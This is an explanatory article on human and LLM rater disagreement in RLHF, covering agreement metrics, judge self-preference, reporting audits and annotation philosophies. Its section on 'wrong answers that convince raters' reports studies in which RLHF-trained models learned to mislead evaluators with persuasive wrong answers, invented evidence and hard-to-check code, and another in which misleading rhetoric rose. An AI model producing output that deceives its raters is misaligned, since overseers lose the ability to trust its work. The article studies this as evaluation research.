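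The 2020 summarisation study fits this pattern. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons, between a model's summary and one written by a person, and about 65% of the time on the hardest, between two summaries from the same RLHF-trained model. If all pairs of the same kind had the same score gap, that gap would be about 2.1 for the easiest kind and 1.2 for the hardest. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons on which anyone expressed indifference. These are probably more common among close pairs, so the full drop in agreement may be larger.

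Agreement between the hired raters and the researchers varied more widely, from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient raters on the easiest. This range therefore reflects the raters' skill as well as the difficulty of the pairs.

### Falling agreement across training rounds

If rater agreement falls from one round of training to the next, the cause may be a change in the mix of comparisons rather than in the raters. Stiennon and colleagues trained their first reward model on 5,404 comparisons between a model's summary and a human-written one, and 5,386 between two summaries from the same model. Suppose agreement is 80% on the first kind of pair and 65% on the second, which gives 72.5% overall. If four-fifths of a later batch were same-model pairs, overall agreement would fall to 68%, even if raters agreed on each kind of pair as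 often as before.

Agreement can also fall within one kind of pair. If training makes a model's responses to a prompt more alike, so that the typical gap shrinks from 1 to 0.2, agreement will fall from 61% to about 50%. Conversely, as a model improves, the gap between its responses and an old baseline's grows, so raters will agree more even though they are no better at judging.

A developer can check whether the raters have changed by including the same comparisons in every batch. If agreement on these repeated comparisons is steady while agreement on new responses falls, the new responses are probably harder to judge. If both fall, the raters may have become less careful, or the developer may have changed the instructions, the pay or the raters.

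Stiennon and colleagues used a related check for drift, a gradual change in raters' standards. Most of their batches included comparisons between summaries from a baseline model and human-written ones, and they tracked how often raters preferred each. The rate stayed roughly constant. This check can detect a growing preference for longer summaries, for example, but it can miss raters becoming less careful. If the baseline's summary is better in half the pairs, careful raters and raters who guess will both choose it half the time. Stiennon and colleagues describe repeating this type of comparison, but not necessarily with the same pairs. Repeating identical pairs lets a developer check how often raters agree and whether the votes on each pair have shifted.

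The fixed set needs to be fairly large. If two raters judge each of 200 comparisons and agree on about 73%, the 95% interval for a change in agreement between rounds is roughly plus or minus nine percentage points. With 1,000 comparisons, it is about four points. The set should include close pairs, since careless raters may still get the obvious ones right. The developer can give the repeated pairs to different people from the same pool to keep raters from answering from memory.

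A developer should report agreement separately for each model version and kind of output pair, along with the number of comparisons. A single figure for the whole project could hide a problem with the raters or suggest one that doesn't exist.

### Wrong answers that convince raters

A fixed set can show that raters are as careful as before, but not that they are right about the newest outputs. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could make wrong outputs harder to catch. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a coding problem. Both tasks had known correct answers.

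The raters were 35 experienced readers and ten students with programming experience. Readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. They judged outputs from models before and after RLHF for 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had written each output.

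For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model on a reward fitted to people's ratings of similar arguments and another on a reward fitted to general chatbot preferences. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate raters who usually tried only two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
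|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Raters approved more outputs after RLHF, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The last column covers only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, the raters' final error rate is higher than if they had guessed between the two answers.

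Less effort doesn't explain the errors, because the programmers spent slightly longer on the outputs written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540 for those written before) and ran slightly more tests. The trained model's incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. In the reading task, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable.

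An agreement figure would barely have reflected this change. Suppose all wrong outputs are equally convincing and raters judge them independently. In the first row, agreement between two raters on wrong outputs would rise only from 52% before RLHF to 55% after it, while the share that both approved would rise from 17% to 42%. For programming, agreement would fall from 58% to 50%, while the share that both approved would rise from 9% to 23%. If some wrong outputs convince nearly everyone and others almost no one, agreement would be much higher in every case.

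Adding raters could increase the share of wrong outputs that are approved after RLHF. Under the same assumptions, a majority of three raters would approve 37% of the wrong outputs in the first row before RLHF, slightly fewer than the 41% that one rater approves. After RLHF, the majority would approve 72%, compared with 65% for one rater.

### How strong is the evidence?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems with the training. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the training code cut them to 482. The researchers had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it classed about 86–88% of examples as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive the passage at all. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to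 answer correctly, though it could still earn a higher reward by making its answers sound convincing.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two reading setups. They gave both the language model and the reward model enough of the passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. RLHF then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they again gave the models too little of the passage but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to learn, but the original result also depended on the older model or how the researchers prompted it.

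In a reply published with another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen's team argues that the setup was realistic because people with limited time can't check long documents either. They also point out that shortened inputs are common in popular training software.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human-rater part of Wen and colleagues' study, so its error rates are still evidence that raters can become less accurate when a developer trains a model on a reward that can't check the facts. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and those models' wrong outputs misled raters far less often. But the study is a poor guide to how often training makes raters less accurate in ordinary RLHF, where a developer would normally try to give the reward model the information it needs.

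A later study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), also found that ratings and misleading language can increase together. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the highest satisfaction rating, and vague or misleading statements became more common. On a test of political neutrality, "weasel words" increased by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. These increases are less direct evidence than the error rates in Wen's study, since a reader can notice empty rhetoric without believing it.

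Developers could also test whether a model's justifications help raters or only persuade them. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), 19 undergraduates judged answers to maths problems, some with a justification and some without. Justifications are useful if they lead people to approve more correct answers and reject more wrong ones, but merely persuasive if people approve more of both.

Gold questions can reveal convincing errors too, but only if the developer builds them from the current model's outputs. Raters may easily catch the mistakes of last year's model but miss those of the new one. The developer therefore has to replace the gold questions as the model changes, while keeping the set for measuring drift fixed.

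### When a model judges its own outputs

Developers often use a language model, called a judge, to score responses because it is faster and cheaper than hiring people. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs more than their quality warrants. A judge that usually picks its own answers doesn't necessarily have this bias, since its answers may be better.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tried to separate the two. Eight recent models each answered 620 questions from US doctors, then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

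bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the judge that wrote it

A positive value means that the judge put its own answer closer to first place than the other judges did. All eight judges had a positive bias, averaging 1.22 places. The table shows four of them, with average ranks calculated from the published biases and the share of rival answers that each judge ranked below its own.

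| Judge | Average rank from other judges | Average rank from itself | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

These figures don't give a fair ranking of the judges by bias. Other judges placed Opus second on average, so its bias couldn't have been much higher than 0.97. Random errors can also look like self-preference when a judge's answers are weak. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would give its own answer an average rank of 4.5, which is much better than the 7.0 that Qwen's answers received from the other judges. Random errors can't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the other judges placed its answers near the middle.

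Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the average bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 on the same 200 questions. Removing the scoring criteria left it at 1.26 on a smaller sample. The bias therefore doesn't depend on seeing a name or on those particular criteria. One possible reason is that each model judges answers by the same standard it follows when writing them. A model that writes thorough answers and ranks thorough answers highly will favour its own even if it doesn't recognise them. The doctors' review of the answers was incomplete, so it is unclear whether doctors would side with each judge or with the other seven.

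*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) examines a different explanation. A model that gets a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, so it will sometimes choose its own wrong answer by chance. The researchers replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checked whether the judge was less likely to choose the replacement.

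On a set of maths problems, a small Llama model gave its own wrong answers a 31% chance of being the better response and other models' wrong answers about 36%, so it had no self-preference. A large Qwen model gave its own wrong answers a 54% chance and others' about 34%, but on only 20 problems. Across 37,448 comparisons, the replacement test accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that the usual method would have found. The judges were mostly older and weaker than those Ansari and colleagues tested, so the share could be quite different for current models.

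*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that self-preference was stronger for outputs that a judge identified as its own, especially in coding. This is compatible with a preference for a familiar style, since the outputs a model can identify as its own are probably the most typical of its style.

In training, the model that judges a pair of responses often wrote both. If it favored all its own outputs equally, that bias would cancel out, just as a strict rater's severity does. But a preference for the model's typical style would still affect the choice, because one response is usually more typical than the other. Training on the judge's choices could make that style more common in the next round, even if human raters don't like it. A developer can check for this by having people judge a random sample of the same pairs in every round.

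### Repeated runs are not separate raters

Running a judge ten times is closer to asking one rater the same question ten times than to collecting ten raters' votes, so it measures the judge's self-consistency. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A and 40% prefer B. A judge that chooses A in 95% of its runs has picked the more popular response, but the 95–5 split does not reflect how many people prefer B.

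In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores varied two to four times as much across three different judges as across ten runs of the same judge. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that one judge gave consistent verdicts 86% of the time, even with a setting that makes outputs more random, while different judges agreed 76% of the time. Running one judge repeatedly therefore misses much of the disagreement between judges.

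Using different models adds variety, but not necessarily as much as there is among people. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners and three models from different companies marked the same 15 answers to a Thai bar exam. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for the models, and the typical standard deviation of the marks for one answer was 1.32 for the examiners and 0.71 for the models. One examiner's marks averaged about 1.6 points below the other two's, so strictness explains part of the difference. But a developer who saw only the models' marks would have thought the answers much less contentious than they were.

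Disagreement between models can still help a developer decide which items to send to more people, even if it doesn't show how those people will split. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagreed with each other much more about texts that also divided human raters.

Adding more models helps less than adding more people if the models make the same errors. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that correlated errors can reduce a large panel of judges to a small number of effective votes. If every pair of judges has errors with a correlation of ρ, a panel of k judges is worth

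k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, a panel of 32 is worth 1.9, and no panel of any size can be worth more than two.

A developer can instead ask a model to predict how people will vote. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) recommends checking whether the model predicts more variance for items on which people disagree more, and whether its predicted vote shares are close to the real ones. Both checks are necessary, because a model that predicts 80% approval when 20% of people approve gets the variance right (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 either way) but the majority wrong.

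### How many raters is a judge worth?

A developer who replaces raters with a judge needs to know how the two compare. Many studies measure the judge's agreement with people against people's agreement with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests AI models for undesirable behaviour, kappa was 0.71 between the judge and human raters and 0.76 between pairs of human raters. The study describes the judge as about as consistent with people as they are with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), where the average kappa between people was 0.801, applied a similar standard to 54 judges and placed 27 in its top tier.

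A judge that meets this standard can replace about one rater. If the developer would otherwise have averaged five raters' judgments, the judge may still be worse than that average.

Resnick and colleagues propose a measure that allows for this, called rater equivalence. It is the smallest number of human raters whose combined judgement would score better than the judge. To calculate it, the developer sets aside one rater, measures how well the judge predicts that person's answers, and repeats this for the other raters. The developer then scores panels of one, two, three or more people in the same way.

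Suppose 80% of raters prefer the more popular response in every comparison. One rater will then match another 68% of the time, while the majority vote of three raters will match another rater 74% of the time, and that of five raters 77%. A judge that matches individual raters 72% of the time is better than one rater but not as good as a majority of three. Even a judge that always picks the more popular response will match individual raters only 80% of the time, so a raw agreement rate of 80% could be the best possible even though it looks mediocre.

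When an item has no objectively right answer, Resnick and colleagues recommend comparing the judge with one rater at a time rather than with the majority label. Missing an opinion that 90% of people share then counts more than missing one that 60% share, whereas scoring against the majority label treats the two mistakes as equal.

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) applied the measure to a judge based on GPT-5. The judge's ratings followed the group average more closely than those of 29 of the 36 human participants, and its rater equivalence was about two. Averaging several AI judges improved the prediction of the group average only a little, whereas averaging more people improved it a lot. A small panel of people would therefore have predicted the average better than the judge did, and would also have shown how much its members disagreed.

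Rater equivalence can change as a model trains, because a judge that predicts people's ratings well for one model's responses may do worse on responses it scored highly. Developers should measure it again for each model version, and separately for the judge's own outputs. Rater equivalence also measures how well a judge predicts people's ratings, which may be wrong. A judge that perfectly reproduced the verdicts of Wen's readers after RLHF would have approved 65–70% of the wrong answers. Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring the judge against correct answers where they are available.

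## What is reported about rater disagreement today?

To interpret an agreement figure, a reader needs to know how many people rated each item, how the developer chose and paid them, and what happened when they disagreed. Researchers in language technology often leave out some of these details, and they rarely report keeping the spread of ratings in the data. Developers of commercial models can publish even less. The section on crowd workers in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, for example, is two sentences long and contains no figures.

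### An audit of 2,667 rating tasks

The largest study of reporting practice is *Who Annotates in NLP?* by Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026). (NLP is natural language processing, the field that studies language software.) The study covers 1,603 papers from 2018–2025 at six leading venues. One paper may describe several rating tasks with different raters or instructions, so the researchers counted each task separately. They used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to fill in a 26-category form for each task from the text of the papers.

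The table shows how often papers gave the details that matter most for interpreting agreement, as shares of all the tasks in each period.

| Detail in the paper | 2018–2021 (766 tasks) | 2022–2025 (1,901 tasks) | All 2,667 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| How researchers recruited the raters | 86.9% | 91.7% | 90.4% |
| Number of raters per item | 68.9% | 63.2% | 64.8% |
| Total number of raters | 49.5% | 68.4% | 63.0% |
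| Whether raters received pay | 37.5% | 63.3% | 55.9% |
| Amount of pay | 18.1% | 31.8% | 27.9% |
| Name of an agreement measure | 34.5% | 42.0% | 39.8% |
| Released guidelines | 20.1% | 39.8% | 34.1% |
| Rater training | 12.9% | 21.0% | 18.7% |

Most of these rates rose, but a smaller share of papers gave the number of raters per item. The total number of raters is a poor substitute, since 20 raters might each have judged every item or a different twentieth of the items.

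Papers named an agreement measure for 1,062 of the 2,667 tasks (39.8%). Some of the other 1,605 had no agreement to measure, because each item had a single rater or people wrote text instead of judging it. Leaving out the 303 writing tasks raises the share to about 45%, and leaving out the tasks with one rater per item would raise it further.

Fleiss's kappa was the most common measure (388 tasks), followed by Krippendorff's alpha (357) and Cohen's kappa (347). Papers gave percentage agreement for only 161 tasks, so readers often can't tell whether a low kappa is due to skewed labels.

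Papers stated an amount of pay for 744 tasks (27.9%), so they can have reported the amount of pay, the number of raters per item and an agreement measure together for at most that share of tasks. The amount could be an hourly rate, a payment per task or a total, so it doesn't always show what raters earned per hour.

### What happened to the disagreements

Papers described no procedure for resolving disagreements in 2,030 tasks (76.1%). These include tasks with one rater per item and tasks where researchers averaged the scores. For the other 637 tasks, the most common procedure was a majority vote (336), followed by discussion until the raters agreed (128). Researchers kept the disagreement as a distribution of labels for only 14 tasks (0.5% of all tasks).

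The practice may be more common in papers on subjective or social topics, such as hate speech and humour, where label distributions made up 25% of the audited procedures for tasks with rating scales. That share represents at most 14 tasks out of 56, because only 14 tasks in the whole dataset used label distributions.

The audit also has no category for whether researchers released the individual votes, so a paper could include every detail that Kunilovskaya and colleagues looked for and still publish only majority labels.

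### How accurate are the audit's figures?

Kunilovskaya and colleagues checked the language model against human coding of 72 tasks from 41 papers. At least two people coded each paper independently, then resolved their disagreements. The model matched the final human coding on 79.9% of entries, with an average alpha of 0.606 across categories. The human coders matched each other on 79.2% of entries before discussion, with an average alpha of 0.585.

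The model's small lead in alpha comes from one category, whether a paper gave the raters' country of origin. Hardly any papers did, so the human coders' alpha for it was −0.052 even though they agreed 88.7% of the time. Without this category, the human coders' average alpha is slightly higher, at 0.61 compared with 0.60 for the model. The model was therefore about as consistent as a human coder, but both averages are below Krippendorff's usual minimum of 0.667.

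The model's accuracy also varied by category. It matched the human coding 90.6% of the time on the kind of pay information given and 84.4% on the agreement measure, but only 71.9% on whether the guidelines were available. The estimate that 34.1% of tasks had released guidelines is therefore rough. If all the errors went in the same direction, the true share could be as low as 6% or as high as 62%, though errors in opposite directions probably cancel out to some extent. The count of 14 label distributions is also uncertain, because the model matched the human coding of disagreement procedures only 79.7% of the time.

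The human-coded papers may also have been easier than average. The researchers started with 61 papers and excluded those where they couldn't settle the number of rating tasks, as well as complicated papers with more than three tasks. Errors could be more frequent in papers like the excluded ones.

Papers described some rater training for 18.7% of tasks. The share of tasks for which readers could tell whether raters were trained may be higher, because the researchers counted papers that said their raters had no training together with papers that didn't mention training.

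The researchers found papers by searching titles and abstracts for 34 terms, such as "human evaluation" and "crowdsourcing". They warn that papers which emphasise human judgement there may also describe it more fully, so reporting in the wider literature could be worse. They compared their results with a random sample of 3,000 papers, of which 1,085 had usable rating tasks. Where the two sets differed significantly, the average difference was 5.2 percentage points and the largest was 18. The differences went in both directions.

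The audit covers only published papers, so it doesn't show what AI developers record about their private training data. Only 353 of the tasks (13.2%) had raters compare or rank items, the usual way to collect data for a reward model.

### Model evaluations say less than dataset papers

Kunilovskaya and colleagues gave each task a completeness score, the share of applicable details that the paper reported. Throughout the period, scores were lower for tasks that evaluated a model's outputs than for tasks that built a dataset. Evaluation papers more often left out how researchers recruited, paid and trained raters and controlled quality.

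The gap remained when the researchers allowed for the year of publication. In a statistical model, the purpose of the ratings was a much better predictor than the year of whether a paper described any quality control. Quality control here meant at least one of rater training, an agreement measure, a procedure for disagreements, or filtering of the ratings afterwards.

The audit can't show whether researchers skipped a step or took it without reporting it, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that they hid something. Researchers building a dataset for others to use may take more steps to control quality, and so have more to report, than those running a quick comparison of two models.

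Either way, readers have less information about ratings that often support a paper's main claim. If a paper reports that people preferred its new model without identifying them, the raters could be the paper's own authors. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suspect that evaluation papers often don't mention this. Authors who share hopes for a model might agree with each other more often than outside raters would.

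### The effect of a reporting checklist

In 2022, the organisers of these venues introduced the Responsible NLP Checklist, which asks authors to consider their data, rating process and ethics. Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested whether the checklist improved reporting. They fitted a trend to the completeness scores for 2018–2021, extended it, and compared it with the actual scores after the checklist was introduced.

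Scores had already been rising steadily. They moved up slightly in 2022 and then rose more slowly than before, so the researchers found no evidence of a large immediate improvement. One explanation they offer is that the checklist made official what many authors had already begun to do. The checklist was based on a 2021 checklist from NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, so authors may have started changing their habits a year early.

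Another possible explanation is that evaluation papers, which report less, became more common after 2022 and pulled the average down. But scores for dataset and evaluation tasks both levelled off at about the same time, so the changing mix can't be the whole reason.

This is weak evidence that the checklist failed. The earlier trend covers only four years, and completeness scores can't keep rising at the same rate indefinitely because they are capped at 100%. The researchers also had no comparison group of similar venues without a checklist. The checklist may even have helped. Scores at two of the largest conferences, ACL and NAACL, started well below those at a third, EMNLP, and the three became more alike after 2022. However, ACL and NAACL were already catching up before then.

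The completeness score is also a rough measure of how much papers tell readers about disagreement. Reporting the raters' level of education counts as much as naming an agreement measure, and the score does not count whether a paper states the amount of pay. A checklist could improve reporting on disagreement without changing the overall score much.

### What a documentation standard asks

Some documentation standards focus on who the raters are. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite data statements, a format from 2018, as an example of work that stresses raters' demographic and linguistic background. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) provides a list of questions for anyone who builds a dataset from crowdworkers' judgements, and it also includes direct questions about disagreement.

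In one question, Díaz and colleagues ask whether the developer analysed patterns of disagreement and what the main findings were. In another, they ask whether the developer looked for the sources of disagreement, and in a third, how individual answers relate to the labels in the released dataset. Other questions cover the exact instructions, how the developer selected raters, and how much the raters earned. Díaz and colleagues also suggest including the disagreement about each item in the dataset, and they warn that a majority vote can exclude the views of minority raters.

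These answers can change how a reader interprets agreement, because kappa alone doesn't show how raters were selected or instructed. In a hypothetical example, Díaz and colleagues describe a developer who collects toxicity ratings for 20,000 tweets. The developer recruits people who have experienced online harassment and rejects anyone who doesn't mark as toxic several tweets that the research team considers clearly toxic. If the remaining raters agree often, part of the reason may be that the developer removed people with a different idea of toxicity. The developer also tells raters to expect different interpretations and to give their own best judgement, which should make them less likely to guess what answer the developer wants.

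But CrowdWorkSheets doesn't ask for the number of raters per item or for an agreement coefficient. A developer could answer its question about disagreement by writing that raters differed mostly over sarcasm, without saying how often. The audit's form asks for the agreement measure and the number of raters, but not for the causes of disagreement. Answering both sets of questions would give readers most of what they need, though neither set asks how often raters repeat their own judgements or whether disagreeing could reduce their pay.

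### What AI developers disclose

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic published papers explaining how they chose raters. OpenAI screened candidates for InstructGPT partly by whether they agreed with its researchers, and it published agreement rates. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Anthropic chose raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. It did not filter them by agreement, but it banned a small number for very poor work. It also let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

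This information matters because the two companies' agreement rates would mean different things. Anthropic's raters had not passed a test of agreement and were free to apply different standards, so we would expect them to disagree more than the other company's raters, even if both groups were equally careful.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* argues that companies often explain such choices only partly or not at all. For example, OpenAI told its raters to make sure that responses were helpful, truthful and harmless, but didn't make clear whether to apply company policy, personal standards or the standards of the wider community. The paper suggests that vague instructions like this may help explain why agreement in RLHF is often low. It also argues that agreement is a sensible check on quality when raters apply the company's standard or judge facts, but not when they are meant to represent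 the public's differing preferences.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is a more recent example. Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. In the section on crowd workers, Anthropic says that it hires them through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", and that it uses only platforms that share its belief in fair pay and follow its standards for workers' wellbeing.

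| Detail | Section on crowd workers in the Opus 5 card |
|---|---|
| Individual votes | Not found |
| Raters per item | Not found |
| Agreement | Not found |
| Pay | A commitment to fair pay, with no amount |

The section therefore shows that people still choose between responses for Anthropic, but it doesn't show whether two people ever judge the same pair. One card also can't establish what the whole industry does. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, as the AI newsletter writer Zvi noted in *AI #195*.

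Open preference datasets can be much more informative if they include individual votes, as MultiPref does, because anyone can then calculate agreement without relying on the developer. Readers can't do this with HelpSteer2's ratings release, which contains only averages. Even individual votes don't show how the developer paid, trained or screened the raters.

### The training-data summary for the EU

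For the EU market, Anthropic also released a seven-page form about Claude Opus 5's training data, the *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). The form has fields for public datasets, private datasets, web pages, user data, AI-generated data, and other sources. It lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the types of text and image content.

The form has no field for who gave these preferences, how many people judged each item, how often they agreed or what they earned. Readers can't tell how much of the preference data came from paid raters rather than users or AI models. Anthropic says it may train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users normally rate responses in their own conversations, so this feedback would rarely include two people's judgements of the same response.

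The form doesn't show the amount of preference data either. Providers choose one of three size ranges for all their text together, and Anthropic chose the largest, more than 10 trillion tokens. A company can complete this public form without giving any agreement figures, though regulators might still be able to ask for them. A provider could describe rater disagreement in the optional box for other information about data processing, but Anthropic entered "Not applicable" there.

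## Should the spread be reported, and in what form?

The same split among raters can mean different things depending on what the developer wants from them. If five people count the spelling mistakes in a text and split 3–2, at least two of them have miscounted. But five members of the public can split 3–2 on how a chatbot should discuss abortion without anyone having made a mistake, and their disagreement may be what the developer most needs to know.

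### What raters are for

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles that developers give raters, often without saying which. Raters can extend the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider. They can give evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, so that their decision counts because they represent the public.

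The raters' role determines what a developer should do when it disagrees with them. If the raters are extending the developer's judgement, the developer can overrule them. If they are giving evidence, it should take their answers seriously, because they may know something it doesn't. If they have authority, it has a reason to accept their decision even when it still thinks they are wrong. Coyne doubts that a single rater could have this authority. A group might, if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to follow its decisions.

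| Role | What disagreement suggests | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgement | Someone misread the standard, or the standard is unclear | The written standard, how often raters match the developer, agreement between raters |
| Evidence about facts | At least one rater is wrong | Accuracy on checkable items, raters' expertise, agreement |
| Evidence about a community's views | The community may be divided | Vote shares, how the developer sampled raters, self-consistency |
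| Authority | People want different things, and a fair procedure has to settle it | How the developer chose raters, the voting rule, who usually loses, any decisions the developer overruled |

Coyne thinks agreement figures should not be used as a quality check for the last two roles, because nobody should expect a divided public to agree. Developers should still report the figures, because for these roles the spread is part of what they set out to learn.

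Questions about authority require the most detailed records. Coyne mentions one defence of majority rule, that people who lose one vote can win others. Suppose 50 raters each judge 100 comparisons and are in the minority 18 times on average. If everyone loses about 18 times, this defence works. If ten raters lose 50 times each and the other forty lose 10 times each, the average is still 18, but a fifth of the raters lose far more often than the rest. The vote splits could be identical in both cases, so a reader would need to know which votes came from the same person to tell them apart.

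Coyne recommends choosing the raters' role for each quality they rate. A developer can reasonably decide for itself whether its chatbot sounds excited or neutral, so raters of style can extend its judgement. Raters who check a medication dose give evidence about a fact, and those who judge whether song lyrics are offensive give evidence about community standards. Who won the 2020 US election is also a factual question, but Coyne would give raters authority over whether a chatbot should answer it, because a refusal raises questions of democratic legitimacy. If a developer asks only which response is better overall, raters may combine all these judgements, and the agreement figure will be hard to interpret.

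Stating the raters' role also makes it harder for a developer to avoid responsibility. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company implies that experts or the public made a decision that the company largely controlled. A reader could notice this if the company said its raters represented the public but also reported dismissing raters who disagreed with its researchers.

### The case for keeping every judgement

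Perspectivism is the view that developers should preserve raters' differing judgements because reasonable people can see the same item differently. The simplest argument for it is that individual votes can be combined into a majority, a mean or a weighted score, but can't be recovered from the final label. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, therefore urge developers to release individual labels and let dataset users decide how to combine them.

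One study tested how well majority labels reflect individual raters' labels in three datasets. For the label "disgust" in an emotion dataset, 27 of 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority. In a sentiment dataset, more than 450 of 1,481 raters had similarly low agreement. White raters in that dataset had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority, and Black raters had an average of 0.37.

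Part of this variation is probably chance. Raters in the sentiment dataset judged only about 40 texts each, so their kappas would have a standard deviation of roughly 0.15 even if everyone had the same underlying agreement with the majority. The observed standard deviation within each racial group was about 0.26, so some of the variation seems real. The gap between White and Black raters is small by comparison. The published test of that gap also implies 2,390 observations, which is more than the number of raters. Differences by gender and politics were not statistically significant. The study is therefore better evidence that majority labels fit some individuals poorly than that they fit one racial group poorly.

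Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, give a deeper reason to keep dissenting votes. A rater whose answers are far from the average is statistically biased but not necessarily prejudiced. If the rater belongs to the community a post is about and understands its context better than the other raters do, the average may be the prejudiced judgement. A developer who removes raters for low agreement could remove the person who understood the post best.

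Perspectivists also point out that hiring more raters often doesn't remove disagreement. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a finding by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski that people still disagree about whether one sentence follows from another even when researchers collect more ratings. A few careless raters therefore can't be the whole explanation. But persistent disagreement alone doesn't show that people hold firm opposing views, since a large group of undecided raters would also stay divided.

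Keeping individual votes doesn't guarantee that a model will learn from raters in the minority. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of model that predict each rater's answers. The models generally did better for raters who tended to agree with others, but not significantly better for raters who had given more answers. Collecting more votes from dissenters may therefore not be enough to represent them well.

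Perspectivists must also decide which answers are acceptable. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a painting of a bird, which a rater could reasonably label "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". The limits are much harder to set for hate speech, and the researchers recommend that developers state them before collecting labels.

### The case for one label

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) agree that surveys of opinion should preserve disagreement, but argue that many applications need a model that applies one standard consistently. A social media company, for example, has to enforce a single content policy, even if reasonable people would have written a different one. In that setting, disagreement is a problem to fix, because either a rater has misapplied the policy or the policy is unclear.

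A written standard can also be more transparent than a set of individual votes, because people can read it, object to a particular rule and ask the company to change it. A standard that emerges from hundreds of people's unexplained judgements is much harder to challenge because nobody has stated it.

Röttger and colleagues tested how much written rules reduce disagreement. They randomly divided 60 raters into three equal groups and had each group judge whether the same 200 Twitter posts were hateful.

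| Instructions | Agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The published figures imply that chance agreement was 67–71% in all three groups, so differences in label frequency can't explain the higher kappa. Raters given the short definition disagreed among themselves as often as raters giving their personal feelings, and the posts that divided raters didn't differ systematically between the two groups. A developer that tells raters only to choose the "helpful" response may likewise be collecting personal opinions, even if it meant to set a standard.

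The experiment shows that detailed rules can make people more consistent, but not that the rules are good. A group can apply a poor standard very consistently, as the UCLA study of television violence illustrated.

Some developers use adjudication, in which one or more people settle the items that raters dispute. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a procedure in which a senior expert decides each disputed item, and recurring disputes lead to changes in the instructions. When experts disagree for deeper reasons, a larger group considers the item and takes a majority vote if it can't reach a consensus. The procedure uses disagreement well, but the final label looks the same whether the experts were unanimous or split.

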